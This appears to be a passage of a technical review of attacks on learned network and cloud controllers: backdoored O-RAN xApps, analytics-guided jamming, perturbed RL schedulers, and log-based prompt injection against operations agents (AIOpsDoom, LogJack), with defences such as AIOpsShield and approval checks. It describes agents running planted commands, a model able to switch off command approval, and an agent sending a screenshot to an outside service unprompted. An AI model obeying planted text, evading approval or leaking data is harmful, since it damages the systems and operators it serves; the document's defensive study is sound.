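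The method runs the controller in a simulator and chooses the signals that a malicious phone sends to it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the most promising branches further, in this case those that lower the controller's reward. The search tries some signals at random and others close to the most damaging one found so far. In the O-RAN tests, a sequence counts as a trigger if it disrupts another phone's previously stable connection.

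Chen and colleagues compared this search with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to find triggers. The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes.

| How often the trigger works | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

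Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in controllers without a backdoor. Its advantage is greatest for the stealthiest backdoors, but it still missed them in about a quarter of searches. A second search would cut the miss rate to about 7% if the misses were independent, but they may not be, because every search could miss an unusually well-hidden trigger.

Once the controller is in service, Plan2Cleanse compares each phone's signals with the triggers it has found. If they match, it simulates several alternatives to the controller's chosen action and uses the one with the best predicted result. Otherwise it does not change the controller's action. With the trigger active, this kept the average data rate above 11.5 GB/s, compared with 12.1 GB/s for a controller without a backdoor.

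Replanning took 26 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a graphics card. That is fast enough for many xApps, but not for one that must respond within 10 milliseconds. The operator also needs a simulator that resembles its network, and the defence cannot detect a trigger that the search missed.

### Network analytics that help a jammer

An attacker can exploit the controller's data without changing it. O-RAN's Y1 interface lets authorised outside companies receive measurements from the near-real-time controller, for example to coordinate traffic or connected vehicles. Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder*, built this interface on a laboratory network and gave a malicious subscriber valid credentials. The subscriber received measurements once a second and forwarded them to a jammer.

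In the first test, the base station sent data to one phone at 4 Mbps about three-quarters of the time and was otherwise idle. A simple rule switched the jammer on whenever the reported data rate rose above a threshold.

| Jammer | Time spent transmitting | Fall in data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 45.4% |
| Guided by the analytics | 73% | 40.5% |
| Random | 56% | 23.4% |

The guided jammer did nearly as much damage as the constant one but was silent 27% of the time, which saves power and makes it harder to find.

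The second test varied the traffic and limited how long the jammer could transmit. The jammer first grouped past measurements into types of traffic, then attacked only the busiest type. When it transmitted 25% of the time, it reduced the data rate by 18.1%, compared with 11.9% for random jamming. When the limit was 10% of the time, the reductions were almost equal, at 11.5% and 11.1%.

The attack works even if the victim is not a learned controller. The analytics it used covered the whole cell, not individual users, but the Y1 specification also allows measurements for a single slice or device. A subscriber with that access could see when a particular device was active, much as a curious edge server can from offloading traffic. The jammer in the study by Shi and colleagues could also read error rates from the feed instead of listening for failure messages.

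Ganiyu and colleagues used measurements that do not exactly match those in the specification, and they wrote their own version of the interface because open-source controllers did not yet support it. Their general point still holds, because authentication does not stop a subscriber from misusing data that it is allowed to see. A network operator could share coarser or delayed figures, but this would also harm legitimate subscribers that need prompt data.

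### What each defence assumes

Access control is the most direct defense against a malicious xApp. The interference detector only needs to read measurements, and only the service that processes them needs to write them. If the database enforced these permissions, the attack by Chiejina and colleagues would fail even if the victim's model stayed the same. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* lists two proposals for tighter control: a service that issues access tokens to xApps, and "zero-trust" designs, in which a program is not trusted merely because it is already inside the system.

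These measures assume that the software enforcing them is sound. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes further checks on messages, data and control logic while the controller is running, but it also treats the controller's internal platform as trusted. No permission system can stop a jammer, or an xApp that makes harmful decisions within its normal authority.

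The other defences depend on knowing something about the attack or the network.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation or adversarial training | Small changes to the controller's inputs | Real attacks resemble those in the tests, and someone can retrain the model |
| Removing unusual variation | Backdoor triggers | The operator has trusted data, and the trigger looks unlike normal traffic |
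| Plan2Cleanse | Backdoor triggers | The simulator is realistic, and the search has found the trigger |
| Suspending learning | False rewards from jamming | The operator notices the attack, and the jamming soon stops |
| Decoy signals | A jammer that looks for busy blocks | The base station has spare power, and the jammer cannot predict its choices |

*ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) adds that adversarial training can weaken a model against new attacks if the model fits the known ones too closely, and that the training may need more computing power than a base station has available.

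A jammer can mislead a controller that keeps learning, but the controller can correct what it learned once the jamming stops. False rewards do not affect a controller with a fixed policy, but if that policy contains a backdoor, ordinary operation will never remove it. An operator that buys a closed xApp therefore needs another controller, or a simple fixed rule, ready to take over.

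## False readings fed to learned schedulers and autoscalers

A fixed rule is a useful fallback only if it copes with bad data better than the learned controller it replaces. Khilji and colleagues tested this in simulation on DeepRM, Decima and the Rossi autoscaler, three well-known learned systems. They predicted that these systems would perform worse than ordinary ones when given late, unusual or hostile data. Most of the predictions failed, often for reasons that had little to do with the learned systems.

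### What the three systems decide

DeepRM, described in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016), decides which waiting jobs to start on a cluster of machines. Its input shows the resources already committed over the next 20 time steps, the needs of the first ten waiting jobs, and a count of the rest. It can start one of the ten or start nothing. The clock stops while it makes valid choices, so it can start several jobs in one time step, but it can't interrupt a job that has started. Its goal is a low average slowdown, which is the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by its running time. A job that waits four minutes and runs for two has a slowdown of 3.

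Decima schedules data-processing jobs made up of stages, some of which need the output of others. It chooses which stage runs next and how many worker processes each job gets. In *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018) tested it on a real 25-machine cluster, where it cut average job completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules.

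The third system, from *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019), changes both the number of copies of a service and the resources each copy gets. *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (Rossi) describes a simpler, related autoscaler that reads the number of copies and their processor use, then adds a copy, removes one or does nothing. The autoscaler keeps a table of the expected long-run cost of each action in each state and updates it while running. In the version that Khilji and colleagues tested, missed performance targets carry 90% of the weight in the cost, resources 9%, and changes to the service 1%.

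### Nine predictions

Khilji and colleagues subjected each system to three disturbances:

- **Delayed readings:** The controller sees the system as it was some time ago. The main tests used a delay of ten seconds, based on telemetry from Google's clusters, except for Decima, whose simulator has its own scale.
- **Heavy-tailed workloads:** A few tasks run far longer than the rest. For DeepRM and Rossi, task lengths followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, in which about 0.6% of tasks last more than ten times the average. In the exponential distribution that simulators usually use, the figure is 0.005%. For Decima, the mix of jobs shifted towards the larger ones in records from Alibaba's clusters.
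- **Hostile perturbation:** An attacker alters the learned controller's inputs with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.05. Rossi's table has no gradient, so the attack on it pushes readings into a different bracket.

Delay and heavy tails affected both the learned controller and the ordinary one. The hostile perturbation affected only the learned one, while the ordinary one read the true state.

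Before the disturbed runs, Khilji and colleagues pre-registered nine predictions, one for each combination of three systems and three disturbances, along with the size of each disturbance and the statistical test. In each case, they predicted that the learned controller would do worse than the best ordinary controller supplied with its code.

They ran both controllers on the same 30 random workloads, or, for Rossi, on 30 separate stretches of one recorded workload. For each run they calculated

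Δ = ordinary controller's result − learned controller's result

Lower is better on all three measures, so a positive Δ means the learned controller did better. An unusually busy workload slows both controllers, so pairing the runs keeps it from distorting the comparison. The table shows the average Δ.

| System and measure | No disturbance | Delay | Heavy tail | Hostile perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
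| DeepRM, slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, completion time | 3.0% faster | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held were for Rossi under heavy tails and hostile perturbation, but Rossi was behind before either disturbance.

### Weak opponents

When readings arrive late, Rossi outperforms the threshold rule by a wide margin because the rule keeps adding copies of the service after there are enough, then removes too many. The number of copies swings between the minimum and maximum allowed, and the load repeatedly reaches about three times what the service can handle.

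Kubernetes' autoscaler is much steadier. By default it checks the load every 15 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, and calculates

copies needed = current copies × measured use / target use, rounded up

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), a service with 50 copies and a measured processor use of 90% needs 60 copies to meet its target of 75%. Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent controller that ignores differences of up to 10% from the target and waits 300 seconds before removing copies, so one late reading can't make the number of copies swing.

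Rossi's lead under delay fell from 965 cost units to 23 against the Kubernetes-style controller, which had lower costs in the other three conditions, by 32 to 52 units. Khilji and colleagues also tried eight combinations of the controller's settings, and Rossi's lead under delay never exceeded 62 units. Rossi had no lead at targets of 60% or more.

The Rossi controller's result also depended on continued learning. Under delay, it beat the threshold rule by 965 units while it kept learning, but lost by 234 when Khilji and colleagues froze its table. The frozen version did badly even without a disturbance, so suspending learning, a defence against jamming in mobile networks, could make a controller like this one perform poorly.

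The baseline compared with DeepRM, a rule that packs jobs tightly, did nothing in 68.6% of the delayed steps because of how the simulation handled choices that were out of date by the time they took effect. Handling those choices more leniently reduced DeepRM's lead by about 63%.

With a delay of 1.0 on its simulator's scale, Decima was faster than the ordinary scheduler in all 30 runs, but the result reversed at 0.25, where the ordinary scheduler was faster in 24 of 30. Khilji and colleagues found no error that would explain the reversal. Decima's advantage under heavy tails was also fragile, since it was faster in only 16 of 30 runs and a few extreme runs accounted for most of its average lead.

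They also could not reproduce Decima's published 21% gain, because the released code includes a simulator but not the real cluster or the tuned rules from the original experiment. After the full 10,000 rounds of training, Decima was 3.0% faster than the best ordinary scheduler in the code. The original 21% figure may still be right.

Khilji and colleagues then compared Decima with a scheduler that they consider stronger, which favours the job with the least work left. Decima won in all four conditions, and they take this as evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on a weak opponent. However, the new scheduler appears to have been weaker than the old one. Under the hostile perturbation, Decima beat the new scheduler by about 150,000 units and the old one by 2,001. If Decima performed the same in both comparisons, the new scheduler must have been much slower.

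### A changed decision and a damaged outcome

The adversarial perturbation changed DeepRM's first choice in 69.8% of the states Khilji and colleagues examined. It also changed Rossi's decision in 20.9% of steps and lowered the probability of the targeted action in Decima from 0.341 to 0.279. Yet DeepRM's lead in average slowdown fell only slightly, from 24.5 to 23.6.

The two results are compatible because many changed decisions don't increase the average slowdown. Suppose a cluster can run one job at a time and two jobs are waiting. Swapping their order counts as one changed decision, however long the jobs are. If both take one minute, the slowdowns are 1 and 2 in either order, for an average of 1.5. If one takes a minute and the other takes 15, the average is 1.03 when the short job goes first and 8.5 when the long one does.

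In the original DeepRM experiments, 80% of jobs lasted one to three time steps, so many swaps would have been harmless. DeepRM can also start several jobs within a single time step, so starting job A before job B may produce the same schedule as starting B first. A changed first choice may not reflect a large change in the policy either, because a small shift can reverse the order of two nearly tied options.

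Khilji and colleagues tested one form of this explanation, which they call action redundancy. If DeepRM is safe because it has many similar options, removing options should make the attack more harmful. They trained new versions of DeepRM that could see only three jobs or one, instead of ten. The attack did no detectable damage to the three-job version, just as with ten jobs. The one-job version never learned to schedule well enough to test.

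The test therefore did not support the explanation, but it could not rule it out either. Three similar jobs may be enough to make most swaps harmless, and the simulation did not sort the changed decisions by how much harm they did. Khilji and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Averages can also hide harm to a single job. If an attacker raises one job's slowdown by 50 in a workload of 100 jobs, the average rises by only 0.5, which is less than the change measured for DeepRM. The Rossi cost score has a similar weakness because it gives changes to the service a weight of only 1%. Without any attack, Rossi changed the service about 1,500 times in each stretch of the workload, compared with 56 times for the threshold rule, with little effect on the score. An attacker who caused constant restarts would also barely affect it.

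In one run, at ε = 0.2, four times the main setting, the DeepRM simulation never finished. Khilji and colleagues considered this perturbation unrealistically large and left it out of their main conclusions. But an attack that stops a scheduler from ever completing its work is a successful denial of service, and it would be useful to know how far below 0.2 the failure begins.

### Attackers who plan ahead

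The fast gradient sign method doesn't account for how much damage the controller's new choice will do, so it treats swapping two identical jobs the same as putting a long job ahead of a short one. DeepRM had learned to keep some capacity free for short jobs that had not yet arrived. An attacker could wait until it was holding capacity free and induce it to start a long job, which would then occupy that capacity for up to 15 time steps.

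Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed how much timing matters in five Atari video games. Their attack measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

The attacker waits while c is small, because the agent then has little preference among its actions. When c exceeds a threshold, the attacker alters the image so that the agent takes its least preferred action. In the table-tennis game Pong, this means attacking when the ball is close to the paddle. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step.

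A second attack steers the agent towards a state the attacker has chosen. It uses a model that predicts future images to test 2,000 possible sequences of actions, and repeatedly refines the best 400 to produce a plan. It then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action in the plan, and plans again from the resulting state. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets fewer than 40 steps away. It was less successful in the other two, where randomly appearing enemies made the future hard to predict.

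Job arrivals are random too, so planning an attack on a scheduler may be difficult. But an attacker with a customer account can submit some of the jobs, which makes some arrivals predictable. Both attacks also require more access than most attackers have, since Lin and colleagues could read the agent's preferences and alter everything it saw. Nobody appears to have tried either attack on DeepRM, Decima or Rossi.

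### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the best average result. Robust training looks for the one that does best under the worst disturbance in a chosen set:

max over π, min over δ, of J(π, δ)

Here δ is a disturbance and J is the expected return. Suppose policy A has an expected return of 100 normally and 40 under the worst disturbance, while policy B has 90 and 75. Ordinary training selects A, and robust training selects B. Choosing B lowers the expected return by 10 under normal conditions, in exchange for protection that the operator may never need and that covers only the disturbances in the set.

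Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey ways to defend such controllers. One is adversarial training, which researchers have also tried on xApps. Another is competitive training, which pits the controller against a second agent that learns to disrupt it, though the two may never settle on stable policies. Other methods add noise to the network or prepare it for a range of changes in the environment. Wu and colleagues find that most defences suit particular attacks and generalise poorly to new ones. Many also need a lot of computing power, which is a problem on small edge servers.

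Defences for schedulers should protect outcomes, such as whether a server is overloaded, but some protect only decisions. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (2026) describes a learned component that groups requests before a system assigns resources on nearby servers. Training with a multi-step gradient attack teaches the component to keep each request in the same group despite small changes. This training treats every wrong group as equally bad, even if one mistake wastes a little memory and another overloads a server.

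Timed attacks also cause trouble for detectors. One detector in the survey learns the normal pattern of an agent's actions and raises an alarm when recent actions depart from it. Wu and colleagues note that it is less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks, the kind Lin and colleagues designed. A study of air traffic control, in which researchers used timed attacks during training, is more encouraging.

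Wu and colleagues also note that the field has no common standard for testing robustness. For a scheduler, a stronger test than the one by Khilji and colleagues would let the attacker choose when to act and aim for the greatest long-run harm, with a limit on how often it can interfere. The attacker would also know about any defence and try to get around it. The test would feed false readings to the ordinary controller too, since an attacker who controls the telemetry would probably mislead both. Khilji and colleagues recommend comparisons with controllers that operators really use, tests on physical machines, and separate figures for missed targets, overload, slow responses and the number of changes. They did not test false rewards or interference from other customers.

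### What attackers face today

Khilji and colleagues start from the premise that reinforcement learning is not used in large-scale production. They base this on published accounts of existing systems and did not survey operators. Google's Autopilot, for example, sets capacity from recent statistics and a model trained by supervised learning. They found only simulation evidence for using reinforcement learning to divide resources among jobs, as DeepRM does. Some companies may use learned controllers without saying so, but an attacker with a working gradient attack on one probably has few live targets today.

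False readings are nonetheless a present risk, because ordinary autoscalers also rely on the readings they receive. In the earlier Kubernetes example, with 50 copies at a true processor use of 90%, an attacker who changed the reading to 45% would reduce the formula's result to 30 copies, which would then face 150% of the work they can handle. If the autoscaler waits 300 seconds before removing copies, the attacker would have to maintain the false reading for that long. With this formula, small errors do little harm, since an error of five percentage points changes the result by only three or four copies, but with a neural network there is no guarantee that small errors will have small effects.

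An attacker may be able to mislead a scheduler without falsifying its readings. *JANUS* (2026) describes an attack on satellite networks in which the attacker shapes the traffic that the scheduler uses to decide which areas to serve. The attack misleads rule-based and learned schedulers because both respond to demand.

Production schedulers may come to use learning for only part of each decision. *Learning to Score* (2026) keeps the existing scheduler and uses reinforcement learning only to adjust the weights for scoring machines, partly out of concern that handing over the whole decision would be unsafe. If a scheduler filters machines before scoring them, as Kubernetes does, an attacker who misled the learned part could distort the ranking but could not make the scheduler choose a machine the filters had ruled out.

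## Operations agents misled by text in cloud logs

Operations agents read text as well as numbers, and outsiders write some of the text in a log. Suppose someone tries to log in to a website with a username that does not exist. The site rejects the attempt and records the time, the sender's address and the username in its error log, so that engineers can tell a typing mistake from a bug. But the username can be any text, including a sentence that blames the site's errors on an outdated component and recommends a replacement. An operations agent that later investigates the errors reads this sentence as evidence. If the agent has an administrator's tools, a stranger without an account can influence how it uses them.

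The experiments on this attack used real language models on test systems, and none of them attacked a live service.

### What commercial agents may do by default

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run any action available in Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation described a Review mode, in which the agent asks an administrator before it changes Azure infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which it makes the change and reports it afterwards. The agent defaulted to Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks had their own setting, which defaulted to Autonomous. Unless the customer changed that setting, an alert could lead to an unattended repair if the agent had permission to make it. Even in Review mode, the agent could send emails and query outside data sources without approval.

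Mehta (2026), an engineering manager at Microsoft, describes stricter limits in the August article *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*. According to the article, the agent reads data on its own but waits for approval before every change and cannot delete anything. The article also describes blocking outbound network connections unless a rule allows them, whereas Microsoft's June documentation gave unrestricted outbound access as the default. The product may have changed over the summer, but customers would be wise to check the settings of each response plan.

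AWS started more cautiously. In June, its DevOps Agent's tools could open tickets and support cases but could not otherwise change resources. AWS warned that attackers could plant instructions in logs, and made customers responsible for connecting only trusted data sources. Operators of public websites can hardly meet that requirement, because their logs record text sent by strangers.

AWS then began letting the agent make changes on 25 August (Takayama, 2026, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*). The feature is off by default. An operator must approve each change, and the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. It will not delete resources, even with approval. AWS's standard permissions policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), covers almost everything except services that manage identities and accounts,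 but a separate list of supported actions limits what the agent can do. In Takayama's trial, the agent repaired a missing network route but could not restore a deleted firewall rule because that action was not on the list.

These agents are also gaining access to more systems. In November, Microsoft announced a preview that lets its agent investigate AWS and Google Cloud as well as Azure, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page. Text planted in one provider's logs could then mislead an agent that is allowed to change another provider's systems.

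#### Disclosed flaws

Two Azure SRE Agent flaws disclosed in 2026 involved access to the agent, not planted text. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the first, from April, a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Anyone with a free Azure account could listen to an agent's traffic, according to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure's SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*. Researchers saw the agent return deployment credentials for working web applications. Microsoft later fixed the flaw on its own servers. The second flaw, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), scored 9.9. A missing permission check let someone with limited access gain more.

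AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, an open-source AWS toolkit for building agents. The toolkit's command-line tool asked a person to approve each command, but the language model could control a setting that bypassed this step. Text planted in something the agent read could therefore lead it to run commands without approval.

### A false diagnosis that the agent accepts

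The most thorough study of the attack is by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their automated attack, AIOpsDoom, uses only the target's public website or programming interface. The attacker does not know which agent or language model the target uses, or which requests it logs. The attack has five stages:

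1. **Reconnaissance:** The attacker identifies the target's software and chooses a harmful "repair", such as going back to a version with a known security flaw.
2. **Crawling:** A program lists the pages and functions that accept input.
3. **Injection:** A second program sends faulty requests to each of them, with the attacker's text in one field after another. Some of the resulting error records include the text.
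4. **Activation:** The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
5. **Exploitation:** If the agent or an engineer carries out the repair, the attacker uses the weakness it creates.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, all demonstration applications from the AIOpsLab benchmark. They ran two agent designs, each on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. More than 100 errors within 60 seconds triggered an alert. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, downgrade a service or weaken a security setting.

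Across 180 trials, the agents proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time. The rate was 97% for the social network, 92% for the shop and 82% for the hotel service. The hotel service recorded only the web addresses of requests, and the encoding of those addresses often garbled the attacker's text. The shop produced only about five or six records containing that text for every 100 requests, compared with 75 for the social network. The attack can therefore work even when most requests add none of the attacker's text to the logs.

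The attack succeeded less often with GPT-4.1 (84%) than with GPT-4o (96%). GPT-4.1 more often identified the planted text as something that did not belong in a log. However, the attack still succeeded in 82% of trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination.

An attack counted as successful in these tests if the agent proposed the harmful repair, even if nobody then broke into the system. Another language model judged whether the repair matched the attacker's. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 14%. The applications had no real faults, so the agent had few explanations to consider besides the planted one. During a real outage, it might find the true cause first.

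The attack can also work without an alert. In 15 further trials, Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the applications without any report of a problem, as an agent on a fixed schedule would, and proposed the attacker's repair in 11.

#### Why a blunt command fails

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, each attached to the same kind of harmful repair. They tested these on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to fool, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of trials, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

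Developers train models to resist planted orders to abandon a task, and such orders are easy to spot. A false diagnosis is harder to spot because the agent is already looking for a cause and a repair, and the planted text supplies both. The cause seems to explain the errors that the attacker has just created, and the repair follows from the cause. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system finds a shortcut that appears to meet its goal, whereas here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

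The agent can make a false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, it looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the result would have seen a correct technical detail that outsiders were not supposed to know.

### Removing outsiders' words from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes text that outsiders control before the agent reads it. This is feasible because software writes most log entries from templates. Entries about failed logins, for example, differ only in the username and in details such as the time and address.

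The operator first runs the crawling and injection programs on its own application, using a unique marker in place of an attack. Any record that contains the marker has a field that outsiders can fill. A language model writes a pattern that picks out this field. A program tests the pattern on versions of the record filled with random characters and returns it to the model for correction if it fails.

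When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the text in each such field with a label, such as a user number. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one user caused 500 errors or 500 users caused one each. Engineers can still read the original records.

The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. They did not test attacks designed to get around the defence.

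Researchers also tested whether the agent, Flash, could still do its job with AIOpsShield in place. On 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, with three runs each, Flash succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. This is limited evidence that the defence preserves performance, because Flash failed every run of five tasks even without it, so those tasks could not reveal a loss. The faults were also ones an agent can diagnose without knowing what visitors typed: wrongly configured network ports and a missing database user. A bug that appears only when a customer's name contains an unusual character would be harder to find if the agent saw only a label in place of the name.

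AIOpsShield can miss a field if the setup never reaches the page that fills it, or if a record has no regular structure. Operators would also need to repeat the setup when a software update adds new error messages. The defence does not protect against an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools or another source of its input. It also does not hide errors, so an attacker could still trigger many real failures in the application and hope that the agent responds badly.

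*Agentic Cloud Decoys* suggests a similar separation for cloud audit logs. The system would shorten the fields that the client fills in and mark them as data, but leave unchanged the fields that the cloud provider fills in, such as the identity behind a request. The paper's prototype does not yet do this.

### Planted commands and eight models

The success of AIOpsDoom might reflect a weakness of two OpenAI models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models from seven companies, using planted commands rather than only false diagnoses. Its benchmark places 42 pieces of text in realistic AWS logs, error reports and software build records. Of these texts, 32 contain an attack and ten are harmless controls. Six attacks try to make the agent run the attacker's code, and many of the others try to widen permissions, copy data or change settings.

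Each agent could read the logs and had tools for running commands. The test system intercepted the commands, so none of them took effect. Shah gave the agents one of three instructions:

- **Active:** Investigate problems, with permission to run commands and fix them.
- **Passive:** Investigate and report, but do not carry out any fixes.
- **Encouraged:** Carry out a fix directly once you find one.

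Every model faced each attack five times under each instruction, for 160 trials in total. The table's first three columns of figures are for the active instruction.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Ran the planted command under the passive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
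| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

The second column counts a trial only if the agent's first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one. The third also counts trials in which the agent wrote a dangerous command itself.

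Text that looked like routine operations work was more effective than an obvious attack. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attempt in all five trials, but ran the planted command in all five when the text cited an invented company procedure. Devstral's stated reason for running one command was that the logs documented the solution.

Under the active instruction, six of the eight models ran planted commands that would have executed the attacker's code. The two Claude models never did. Encouraging the agents to act raised the number of successful attacks from 22 to 28 out of 30 for GPT-4o but lowered it from 29 to 19 for Llama.

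The passive instruction greatly reduced attack success for most models, but even a rate near zero can matter when an attacker can easily try again. At Gemini's rate of 1.9%, an attacker whose text reached 50 investigations would succeed at least once about 62% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

#### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Shah concludes that noticing an attack and resisting it are different abilities. Claude Sonnet noticed the attack in 115 trials but ran dangerous commands in 31. It wrote these commands itself during its investigation, and none was a copy of the planted command.

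These totals do not prove the point. Because 115 and 31 add up to less than 160, Sonnet may have run the dangerous commands only in trials where it had noticed nothing. A single case involving Gemini is better evidence. Gemini recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the outside address to which the command would have sent data, but it still followed the rest of the advice and changed a setting on a production system.

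Models can also avoid running a planted command without detecting the attack. In at least 74% of its trials, Devstral neither reported an attack nor ran the planted command. It may have chosen a different repair, in which case it would have little protection against planted text that suggested a better one.

#### What the harmless controls showed

The ten controls contained realistic errors but no attack. Some reported incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the steps they had taken. Under the active instruction, Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of control trials, so it was unsafe with this access even without an attack. Under the passive instruction, no model ran dangerous commands in the control trials.

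Claude Opus ran dangerous commands in 18% of control trials and 15.6% of attack trials. The attacks therefore did not make it more dangerous overall, although it copied the planted command 14 times. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in 50 control trials but ran them in 19.4% of attack trials, which suggests that the planted text influenced it even though it never copied a command. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not check how accurate the patterns were, so some of the commands may have been reasonable repairs.

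### Results from older models

Shah ran these tests in April 2026, and newer models have since replaced the tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), published in May, tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so it does not settle how current models would behave. Pandey and Bhujang asked the model to act as a security analyst, but gave it no tools and had it only classify artificial log entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

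Direct orders to ignore instructions never made the model classify a malicious entry as harmless. False claims to be a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time. Fake formatting, which made the log seem to end with an official verdict, corrupted 96% of summaries. Those summaries left out the attack or played it down without labelling it harmless, so a monitor that checked only for that label would have missed them.

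The strongest defence marked log fields as untrusted data and limited the model's answers to fixed options. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Those averages include two kinds of attack that rarely or never worked. For attacks that used false authority or fake formatting, the average fell from about 51% to 24%.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended classification test, but none succeeded against the real model. Relying on results from older models can therefore lead operators to overestimate the danger of one attack and overlook another. The newest models may well resist the text in *LogJack*, but an operator would also have to test them with new text.

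### Filters, command checks, read-only tools and approval

An input filter scans text for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads it. This is the easiest defence to add, and it performed worst. Of the 32 attacks in *LogJack*, Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none. An open-source filter caught one and raised a false alarm on a control. Amazon's filter has no score because it does not inspect the results of an agent's tools.

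Every filter Shah tested caught the same attacks when the text appeared without the surrounding log. Shah's explanation is that filters learn to recognise direct orders, and that timestamps and service names make the text look ordinary. False diagnoses are even harder to catch, because a sentence about an outdated server is not suspicious in itself. Filters from Microsoft and Meta caught none of the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15%. AIOpsShield avoids this problem by removing outsiders' text whether or not it looks suspicious.

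Command checks examine an agent's actions before it takes them. Shah proposes letting the agent read freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking shell commands and changes to identities and permissions. Such a check works even if nobody has noticed the attack. Shah reports that dangerous commands are easier to recognise than planted text, but gives no detection rates. A check should easily catch a command that downloads and runs an unknown program. A downgrade would be hard to catch because it is a normal repair when an update goes wrong. Downgrades were the most successful of the three attack goals in the AIOpsDoom tests, at 93%.

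Read-only tools give firmer protection than an instruction not to make changes. Under the passive instruction in *LogJack*, the agents still had tools that could make changes, and Llama used them. Without those tools, no planted text could have made any model change the system. Bilal and colleagues also found fairly good evidence that agents are useful for retrieving information and diagnosing faults, which read-only tools allow, and much less evidence that they are useful for carrying out changes.

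An agent with read-only access can still leak data. During a test at Microsoft, an agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool to do it, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and sent the image there. No attacker had prompted it to do this. Read-only agents therefore need limits on outgoing connections too.

AWS advises developers to give read-only access to the agent that reads outsiders' text, and to keep it separate from the agent that directs trusted actions. The separation stops planted text from reaching the second agent directly. But if the first agent accepts a false diagnosis and passes it on in its own words, the second receives the attacker's advice from a source it trusts.

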